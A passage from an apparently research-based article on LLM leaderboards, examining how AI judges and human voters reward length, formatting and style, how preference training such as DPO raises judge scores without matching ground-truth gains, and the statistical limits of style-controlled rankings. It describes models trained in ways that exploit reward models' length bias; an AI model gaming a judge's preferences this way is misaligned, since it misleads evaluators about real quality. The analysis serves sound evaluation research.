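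Variants usually differ in true strength, so the best score reflects real quality as well as luck. Suppose the true strengths of the ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each score again has an error of about 8. The best score would be about 26 points above the variants' average, and about 20 of those points would be real and would remain after any number of new votes. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates by Cohere's internal measures. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

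LMArena argued that any substantial gain from testing must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This follows if "better" means preferred by voters. But voters may prefer a variant for its lists and warmer tone, and that advantage would persist with fresh votes just as an advantage in accuracy would. Style control could remove only the part of it that comes from features included in the regression.

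### Training on Arena data

Developers also get data from private variants, because each one receives prompts from the site's users. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies that serve a model through their own interface see every prompt sent to it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could often get only public data or request 20% of the data involving their models.

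Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of the battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

LMArena objected that an estimate of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and said the correct share was 40.9%. In the revised paper, the shares for open-weight and fully open-source models total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is a legitimate reason, but the practice also gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

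The data could help a company prepare for later votes because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

To test what such data could do for a model, they then fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, for the same number of steps. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code. GPT-4o compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the three models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known correct answers on many academic subjects.

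| Arena share of training data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Against this opponent, the increase is equivalent to about 205 rating points, and roughly three quarters of it came with the first 30% of Arena data. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, though not steadily. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena's type of prompt and didn't carry over to general ability.

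LMArena replied that the experiment provides no evidence of a gain on Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. But that correlation was measured on existing models and might not hold for a model trained on prompts much like those in the test. LMArena's objection is therefore valid for the size of the gain, although the model might still have won more human votes.

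The MMLU result is also limited, because a model could become much better at debugging a user's code or planning a trip without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. The experiment changed the training prompts and example answers together, and the win rates include any advantage from length or formatting. The model may have learned to handle difficult requests, to write in a style that GPT-4o favors, or both. A comparison that held length and style fixed would have helped separate these possibilities.

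### Evidence of intent

Zuckerberg's statement is the strongest evidence of intent, because he described one version tuned to top a particular leaderboard and a released version without that tuning. LeCun's account is consistent with this but adds little, because he was not close to the work. Zuckerberg's statement establishes only that Meta was aiming for the score, not whether the tuning made the answers better for readers.

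Testing 27 private variants gave Meta ample opportunity to pick the one voters liked best, but the number of variants doesn't show how Meta used the results. It could have been comparing them for safety or speed. Likewise, the experiment with Arena data shows what a developer could gain on a related benchmark by training on such data, but it isn't evidence that any company did so.

A drop in a model's score after adjusting for length and formatting is even weaker evidence that the model was tuned to win comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's lists and the long answers of open models on AlpacaEval could come from developers trying to rank higher on a leaderboard, or from the developers' raters finding such answers easier to read.

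## Which training gains remain when style is accounted for

Tuning a model to win votes may also make it better, so knowing that a developer did this doesn't tell us how much of a gain is real. It is more useful to compare the same model before and after preference optimization on three measures: raw win rate, win rate adjusted for length or style, and scores on ground-truth benchmarks, which have known correct answers.

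Suppose training raises a model's raw win rate from 20% to 35%. If the length-controlled win rate rises only from 20% to 21%, most of the raw gain came from longer answers. If it rises to 33%, most of the gain came from something else, which could be better advice or just more formatting, such as bold type. If the model also solves more maths problems, it has become better at maths, whatever caused the gain in win rate.

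Few studies report raw win rates, style-adjusted win rates and ground-truth results together, so the evidence has to come from several incomplete comparisons. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 published methods and datasets for training chat models and found that eight were evaluated entirely by AI judges in the main text of their papers. Its own experiments included ground-truth tests but didn't adjust the judge's scores for style. Zhao and colleagues compared training methods on AlpacaEval and reported raw and adjusted win rates, but no ground-truth results.

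### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Comparing two entries on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 is a simple way to measure how much of a gain remains after length control. Both come from Samba-CoE v0.2, a system by the chip maker SambaNova. According to SambaNova's *Samba-CoE v0.3*, a router in v0.2 passes each question to one of five models with seven billion parameters each. One entry uses a single answer per instruction, and the other uses best-of-16 selection, as Snorkel's did. Like preference training, selection favours whatever the scorer rates highly, although it doesn't change the model.

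In Dubois and colleagues' results, selection raised the raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and the length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%. The gain was 5.2 points before adjustment and 3.9 after, so 75% of it remained. In log-odds, the gains were 0.28 and 0.19, so only about 66% remained. The two shares differ because the raw win rates were further from 50%, where a percentage point corresponds to a larger change in log-odds. Log-odds are the better measure here because length control is applied on that scale. Both shares are rough because each win rate is based on only 805 instructions.

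The gain that remains after length control would be more informative if SambaNova had said what it used to score the sixteen answers. Snorkel's developers used PairRM for the same purpose. SambaNova's post on the next version also reports best-of-16 results without naming a scorer. If the scorer gave higher scores to the same formatting as GPT-4 Turbo, the selected answers would have been well formatted, and length control would not have removed that advantage.

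### Reward gains at equal length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made an early attempt to separate length from the other effects of preference training. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences, each time fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning to raise the reward. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, the preferences were synthetic. A model wrote one answer when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful, and the first counted as the preferred answer.

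To measure improvement at equal length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they compared the average reward before and after training, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The non-length share of the gain is

non-length share = average reward gain within buckets / overall reward gain.

In an invented example with two length buckets, short answers start with an average reward of 0.2 and long ones with 0.8. Training raises the average by 0.05 in each bucket and also changes the mix from 80% short answers to 80% long ones. The overall average rises from 0.32 to 0.73, a gain of 0.41. Only 0.05 of that gain came from better answers at a given length, so the non-length share is 12%.

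| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Overall reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length buckets | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because answers more than doubled in length, so few length buckets contained many answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The non-length shares were then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Stack's share may be high partly because its answers were already close to the length limit, leaving the model little room to gain reward by writing more.

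These shares describe the reward model's scores, which may not match what a reader would value. Singhal and colleagues also compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, using a simulated panel of twelve annotators running on OpenAI models as the judge. For this test, they trained another set of models with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

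| Win rate over the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on preferences in all three cases, but longer answers did not always win. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made the WebGPT and RLCD answers longer but lowered their win rates to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

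If so, some of the improvement may have been useful to readers even though length was the only goal. But the models trained on human choices, upvotes and synthetic preferences did no better with this judge than models trained to hit a word count. The likely cause is that the reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in the data. In WebGPT, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs, but when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

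Training could also produce gains without extra length. Singhal and colleagues discarded some of the Stack training pairs so that the preferred answer was as likely to be shorter by a given amount as longer by the same amount. After training on these balanced pairs, the model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat those of the model from standard training 57% of the time. The standard model had beaten the starting model 58% of the time. If the judge's preferences were transitive, the balanced model would beat the starting model about 65% of the time.

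Balancing didn't work everywhere. The WebGPT reward model became hardly better than guessing, and the balanced RLCD model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. On WebGPT, just rescaling the reward during training kept answers to 128 tokens, and these won 49% of comparisons with the 230-token answers from standard training. The extra 100 tokens had increased the reward without noticeably improving the win rate.

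### Methods that discourage length

Later training methods build a correction for length into the training formula. DPO in effect gives each answer y to a prompt x the reward

r(y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model in training would write the answer and π₀ is the starting model's probability. Training increases the reward of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can accumulate larger rewards. If training added 0.01 per token, a 400-token answer would gain 4 and a 200-token answer would gain 2.

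Length normalization divides each reward by the number of tokens, so both answers in this example would gain 0.01. SimPO uses this division, drops the starting model from the formula, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. R-DPO keeps DPO's reward but subtracts a penalty proportional to length.

Developers also now commonly create preference data by having the model write its own training answers and using a reward model to choose among them, as *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains. For example, Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt, then used a reward model called ArmoRM to pick the best and worst as a training pair.

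Training with RainbowPO, which combines length normalization with other changes to DPO, raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 51.7%. Because the win rate is adjusted for length, length is unlikely to explain much of the gain, but part of it could come from formatting or a tone that both ArmoRM and the judge score highly. Not every training method produced a gain. A model that Zhao and colleagues trained with ORPO scored 22.9%, the same as the starting model.

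In the same experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained models with one pass over the data and with three, and had both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B judge them. Each gain in this table is the three-pass win rate minus the one-pass win rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Change in average length (characters) | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | Llama-3-70B, raw | Llama-3-70B, length-controlled |
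|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +295 | +6.6 | +5.7 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| RainbowPO | +195 | +5.4 | +3.6 | +5.1 | +2.6 |
| SimPO | +113 | +3.4 | +0.4 | +2.2 | −1.0 |

Most of DPO's gain remained after controlling for length, although its answers grew the most. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it kept about 86% of the gain, measured in log-odds. SimPO's gain nearly disappeared under one judge and became a small loss under the other. A researcher who saw only raw win rates would have concluded that two more passes helped all three methods.

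The gains are small enough for chance to matter. The standard error of each raw win rate under GPT-4 Turbo is about 1.4 points, so SimPO's raw gain may have been due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also retuned some settings for the longer DPO and SimPO runs, so those runs differed in more than the number of passes.

### What AI judges rewarded in Feuer and colleagues' tests

Ground-truth tests can show whether gains like these extend beyond an AI judge's preferences. Feuer and colleagues first compared eight leading models' scores on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM, which use questions with known answers, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The human votes correlated somewhat better with LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68). All these figures are rough because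 they come from only eight models.

Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions to find out what the AI judge was rewarding. The judge now had to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict, and was told not to favour longer answers. The researchers tried four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and measured how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

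| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style scores were almost interchangeable with overall scores, and conciseness hardly mattered. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness. They describe one highly ranked small model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

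The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A judge that already prefers one answer may also give it a better mark for style, because style is the vaguest of the five criteria. Correctness also had a high correlation, probably because models that write well are often more accurate. In the instructions, "style" covered varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, while long lists and generic introductions counted as faults, so the result doesn't mean that markdown decided the verdicts.

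In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed the answers themselves, making four altered versions of each answer from their top-scoring model. They made one version incorrect by changing one important fact by hand. In an answer about building a chatbot, for example, they changed advice to put extracted data into a consistent format into advice to leave it inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini, which also served as the judge, wrote the other three versions under instructions to keep the meaning. One used a bland, repetitive vocabulary, another was as concise as possible, and the last was rude and sarcastic.

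| Version | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Bland | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

These figures are shares of the original score, so a model that started with a 40% win rate would fall to about 35% if every answer contained an error and to about 15% if its answers were concise.

A 13% penalty for putting a serious error in every answer is clearly too small if accuracy matters. The 63% penalty for conciseness is harder to interpret because the shortening removed content. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to delete helpful tips and all comments in code. In the chatbot example, the short version omitted the kinds of missing data that might cause errors and named fewer software libraries. Some of the penalty was therefore for giving less help. The edits also differed in size, since the error affected only one sentence of a long answer while the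 shortening changed nearly all of it.

The judge also penalised some attempts to look authoritative. When Feuer and colleagues added real but loosely related references to the end of each answer, the score fell by 49%. When they instead worked more closely related references into the text, it fell by 48%. The judge's output often described the citations as unnecessary, much as GPT-4o-mini had penalised obvious filler in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

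### Before and after preference training

Feuer and colleagues then tested whether higher scores from the judge came with better results on questions with known answers. They combined 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items, into SOS-Bench, which has sections on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The world knowledge section also includes maths, coding and reasoning.

They started with Llama-3-8B models trained on three collections of example conversations (Tulu, Magpie and UltraChat) and applied DPO to each, using about 60,000 preferences from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and a later version of GPT-4 was the judge on Arena-Hard.

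| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu with DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie with DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat with DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

For Magpie, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score. Safety rose by 5.0 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3, and world knowledge fell by 1.8, with a margin of about 0.5, so both changes are clear. Instruction following rose by 1.9, but its margin of error is about 3.5, so that change could be chance, as could the changes in instruction following for Tulu (+0.7) and UltraChat (−2.0). Tulu and UltraChat also lost knowledge, and their safety scores hardly moved.

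Tulu and Magpie improved about equally on Arena-Hard when their gains are measured in log-odds. Each gained about 1.15, or roughly 200 rating points, although Tulu's score rose by 8.1 points and Magpie's by 22.8. Yet Magpie's safety score rose by 5.0 points and Tulu's by only 0.4. Two models can therefore improve equally in the judge's ratings while one gains far more on a ground-truth test.

Arena-Hard's judge scored Magpie far higher than Tulu, but Tulu scored higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, a set of ground-truth tests, both before and after DPO. Someone choosing between them by Arena-Hard score would have picked the model that was less knowledgeable, less safe and probably less reliable at following instructions.

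Other training methods gave a similar picture. Feuer and colleagues trained the UltraChat model with five of them.

| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

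Every method at least doubled the Arena-Hard score, but none improved all three ground-truth scores. The three methods the judge scored highest had the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. R-DPO's length penalty made little difference to any of the results. Only ORPO kept the model's world knowledge, but it lost almost 5 points on safety.

The two tables give different results for UltraChat. The starting model's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 in one and 4.4 in the other, and its safety score after DPO is 48.5 in one and 46.8 in the other. DPO therefore makes the model slightly safer in one table and less safe in the other, so UltraChat's results can't support a claim in either direction.

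Most of the gains on ground-truth tests came from the earlier stage of training, in which a model imitates example conversations. Larger datasets with more varied prompts improved knowledge, instruction following and safety at this stage, but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow the same pattern.

Some of the drop in knowledge scores after DPO may come from how the model presents its answers rather than from lost ability. Many of the tests mark an answer correct only if it matches the expected text, so a correct answer presented differently can be marked wrong. Feuer and colleagues found that one model's average on LiveBench ranged from 18.8 to 24.1 depending on which template marked the start of each conversation turn. Presentation can therefore affect ground-truth scores as well as win rates.

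The DPO comparison also covered only models with eight billion parameters and preferences from one dataset. Feuer and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers saw a similar loss of knowledge in 2022, but only in small models. The Arena-Hard scores were not controlled for length or style, so there is no way to tell how much of Magpie's 22.8-point gain would remain with such a control.

### How well supported each gain is

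| Support | Gains |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth tests confirm a gain | Magpie's safety after DPO; the effect of larger and more varied sets of example conversations |
| The gain survives a check on length, but has no ground-truth test | RainbowPO's training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct; two more passes of DPO; the length-balanced Stack model; best-of-16 selection in Samba-CoE |
| The gain mostly disappears at equal length | Two more passes of SimPO; WebGPT's increase in reward |
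| The judge's score rises, with no adjustment and no matching ground-truth gain | Tulu's rise on Arena-Hard after DPO; the effect of Arena data in Singh and colleagues' experiment |

A ground-truth result is evidence only about the ability tested. Magpie's better safety score is good evidence that DPO made the model safer, but it does little to explain why the judge preferred the model's answers on coding and maths questions. Magpie did slightly worse on coding and maths tests.

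Among the gains without a ground-truth test, the length-balanced Stack model's has the strongest evidence that length isn't the explanation. Its answers became shorter and still won, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a regression to estimate the result at equal length. RainbowPO's gain is much larger, but Zhao and colleagues chose its settings by AlpacaEval score. In both cases, an AI judge may have rewarded some feature of the writing other than length.

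A gain that disappears at equal length may still have been useful. If WebGPT's longer answers explained more, readers could have benefited, and grouping answers by length would hide that benefit. The comparison with the 128-token answers makes this less likely, because the judge rated those about as highly.

All these experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. They show that an AI judge's scores can rise a lot without comparable gains on ground-truth tests, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in the much larger models companies release now.

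### Gains in clarity and tone

Training can improve a model's answers without raising its score on benchmarks that check for a known correct answer. If the question were how long to soft-boil an egg, a program might give full marks to any answer containing "six and a half minutes". An answer that gave the time in the fourth paragraph would then score the same as one that began with it, although a cook would find the second far more useful.

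Training that made a rude model polite would also be a real improvement, though none of the knowledge tests could detect it. A ground-truth benchmark would score polite and sarcastic answers equally if they contained the same facts. Feuer and colleagues treat the 96% penalty for sarcasm as a sign of bias, since sarcasm is a minor fault compared with a factual error. But most people who ask for help with a spreadsheet don't want an assistant that mocks them, and many would stop using it.

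An unexplained gain also isn't always a gain in clarity. If the two readers in Soumik's test are typical, much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown is for formatting that people don't find clearer.

Researchers could test clarity by giving each reader one version of a recipe or a set of tax instructions at random, then recording how long the task took and how many people got it right. Tone is harder to test through behavior, because people may return more often to a considerate assistant but may also return to one that flatters them. Researchers would have to check whether the assistant's advice led to good decisions.

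## What a change of rank under adjustment can prove

When a model falls after a leaderboard adjusts for style, it is tempting to conclude that the judge had overrated it. That conclusion follows only if four things are true:

- The judge rewards style.
- The regression measures that reward correctly.
- The style adds nothing to the quality of the answer.
- The change of rank is too large to be due to chance.

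Experiments that kept the content of answers the same have shown that many AI judges reward style. The controlled experiments with people were small, so the evidence about human voters comes mainly from regressions on ordinary votes. The claim that human voters reward style therefore depends on those regressions being right.

### Two worlds with the same votes

In the earlier example with the invented models L and S, L won 520 of the 800 comparisons in which its answer was much longer (65%) and 80 of the 200 in which the answers were about equally long (40%).

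To run the regression, let x be 1 when L's answer is much longer and 0 when the lengths are about equal. The log-odds that L wins are

s + γx,

where s is L's lead in strength and γ is the reward for length. The 40% gives s = −0.405 and the 65% gives s + γ = 0.619, so γ = 1.024. Setting x to zero predicts that L would win 40% of comparisons at equal length. L therefore leads the raw ranking and S leads the adjusted one.

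At least two situations could have produced these votes. In the padding case, length sways the judge without making the answers better. L's 800 long answers are filled out with sentences that carry no information, and S gives the better answer to 60% of the prompts of each kind. A judge who ignored padding would have chosen L 400 times, so L gained 200 votes from padding.

In the completeness world, length does not affect the judge's votes. L's 800 long answers include steps and warnings that S leaves out, and they are better than S's answers 65% of the time. On the other 200 prompts, L adds nothing, and its answer is better only 40% of the time. All 600 votes for L go to the better answer.

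| | Padding world | Completeness world |
|---|---|---|
| L's wins when its answer is much longer | 520 of 800 | 520 of 800 |
| L's wins at about equal length | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| L's raw win rate | 60% | 60% |
| L's adjusted win rate | 40% | 40% |
| Prompts on which L gave the better answer | 400 | 600 |

The regression uses only the winners and the lengths, which are the same in both worlds, so it returns the same adjusted ranking in both. That ranking is right in the padding world, where the judge had overrated L, but it puts the worse model first in the completeness world. Collecting more votes would make the 65% and the 40% more precise, but it wouldn't show which world we are in.

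### Mediator or confounder

Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, a path from model to verdict that the regression should leave out. Length is a mediator in both invented worlds, because L would lose votes in either if its answers were cut to the length of S's. It would lose them in the padding world because the judge would no longer be swayed by length, and in the completeness world because the answers would lack the steps and warnings. The worlds differ only in whether the path is undesirable, which can't be determined from the votes.

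A confounder, like the step-by-step reasoning in LMSYS's example, raises a different problem, and it could also produce the same 1,000 votes. Perhaps the 800 prompts are coding questions, on which L is the stronger model and also happens to write long comments that nobody reads. Without the comments, L would still win 65% of those comparisons. The regression's figure of 40% at equal length would then be wrong, whatever anyone thinks of long answers.

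If the site pairs models at random, a model's style doesn't affect which prompts and voters it gets. Style therefore can't confound the raw ranking, which is a fair estimate of whose answers voters prefer. The adjusted ranking estimates whose answers they would prefer if the styles matched, but confounding can bias this estimate.

### Models that never write short answers

The regression could separate L's strength from the reward for length only because L sometimes wrote answers as short as S's. If L had written much longer answers in all 1,000 comparisons and still won 600, the votes would determine only the sum, s + γ = 0.405. The models could be equally strong and the judge could favor length (s = 0, γ = 0.405), or L could be better and the judge could be indifferent to length (s = 0.405, γ = 0). Both explanations would fit the votes perfectly, but L's win rate at equal length would be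 50% under the first and 60% under the second.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. To estimate a treatment's effect, they need both treated and untreated people in every group they study. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that positivity for length control means observing both long and short answers from every model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

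D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected a failure of positivity in one of their own results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate answers by the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, almost the length of an answer from AlpacaEval's baseline. Its length-controlled win rate looked too high beside its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, where it had improved only from 41.5 to 43.9. Another version of the model, which learned from GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of the Llama model's answers, reached 49.1 on the same questions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test whether a failure of positivity was the cause, but they suggested prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers until both kinds are available.

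Arena's style control can adjust the score of a model that writes only long answers, because all models share one length coefficient. The adjustment assumes that voters treat this model's extra words as they treat other models'.

### When verdicts contain no information about bias

Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for a common way of correcting AI judges. Each answer has an unknown quality q and a fixed trait x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. Leaving aside the order of presentation, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer a to answer b are

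q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b),

where c is the judge's bias toward elaboration. Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount δ and lower c by the same amount:

(q_a + δx_a) − (q_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) = q_a − q_b + c(x_a − x_b).

Every prediction is the same whatever the value of δ, because the verdicts determine only the sum of the quality difference and the bias. If an elaborate answer leads a plain one by 2 on this scale, it may really be better by 2, it may be better by 1 and owe the rest to bias, or it may be no better at all.

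Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of answers that AI judges had compared. They moved c up and down by 1, refitted the qualities each time, and recorded how much worse the model fitted the verdicts. The fit stayed the same to four decimal places in all 48 sets, and also in sets with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software will still report a value for c, because the usual method adds a mild penalty on large values, which selects one of the infinitely many solutions that fit. In effect, the method attributes to bias whatever part of an answer's success correlates with elaboration. This is correct if elaborate answers are no better than plain ones on average. In simulations, the correction helped when the correlation between true quality and elaboration was below about 0.45 and hurt above it, although this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings.

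On real data, such corrections have both helped and hurt. In the group of LLMBar pairs where the longer answer was usually wrong, correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct choices from 58% to 86%. However, Xu and colleagues fitted that correction using the correct choices, which a leaderboard doesn't have. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people rated the longer summaries higher, and correcting for length lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

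Xu and colleagues propose collecting a few reliable labels and applying the length correction only if the adjusted ranking agrees with them at least as well as the raw one does. With ten or more labels, this test never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. They tried it on only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The test was also very cautious, and even with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading.

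The proof doesn't apply directly to Arena or AlpacaEval, because they rank models. A model's answers vary in length, so the regression can compare the model's results on long answers with its results on short ones. This comparison relies on the assumption that, apart from style and the general difficulty of the prompt, the model's long and short answers are equally good. That assumption is false in the completeness world. If each answer has its own quality, the proof applies again, because a single answer has only one length.

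### Votes on Compar:IA

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It uses human votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. One of the three researchers works for the platform. They kept only decisive votes on conversations in French and measured only the text that each voter had seen before voting. Their main analysis covers 137,113 battles among 116 models.

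They added style differences to a Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS had done in 2024, but scaled them another way, so their coefficients aren't comparable with Arena's. The table shows, for each feature, how much the odds of winning rose with an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Tested alone | With all five formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
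| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Between two equally strong models, 19% higher odds raise the win rate from 50% to 54.3%, and 11% higher odds raise it to 52.6%. The last column uses only the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because the estimate for bold type on those same battles was +20.4% before the model included length and language.

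As in LMSYS's regressions, the estimates shrink because the effect is divided among features that occur together. The apparent effect of lists falls by nine tenths between the first column and the last. None of the columns shows the effect of adding bold type to an answer and changing nothing else.

In the joint model, winning was most clearly associated with a more varied vocabulary, which few people would call a bias. Each standard deviation increase in variety, measured by the share of different words within each stretch of 50, was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that technical terms and specific detail also raise this measure. Adjusting for vocabulary may therefore take credit away from answers that were more precise.

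Formatting may also help the reader. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those participants were studying, not choosing between two chatbots, but the finding makes it hard to assume that formatting has no value.

In the model with formatting alone, the association with bold type was +30.1% when people voted after one exchange, but only +7.4% when they voted after several. Voters may rely on visible structure when they have little else to judge by. But they also choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may have had different questions or tastes.

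### How far models moved on Compar:IA

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small 2603 from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adding length and language therefore more than doubled GPT-5.3's gain, and the votes aren't enough to determine which set of features was the right one.

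Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own control for length and formatting by default. Zilinskas and colleagues switched the control off and on again on 27 July 2026.

| Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st, which will look like a correction to anyone who already believed it was the best of these models. But the same control left Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and widened the gap between them from 10 places to 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 140.3. Treating GPT-5.3's plausible rise as evidence that the control works would mean ignoring the implausible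 Gemini result.

### Agreement with capability benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues also made a systematic comparison. They calculated rank correlations between Compar:IA's rankings and seven benchmarks that don't use preference votes.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
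| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
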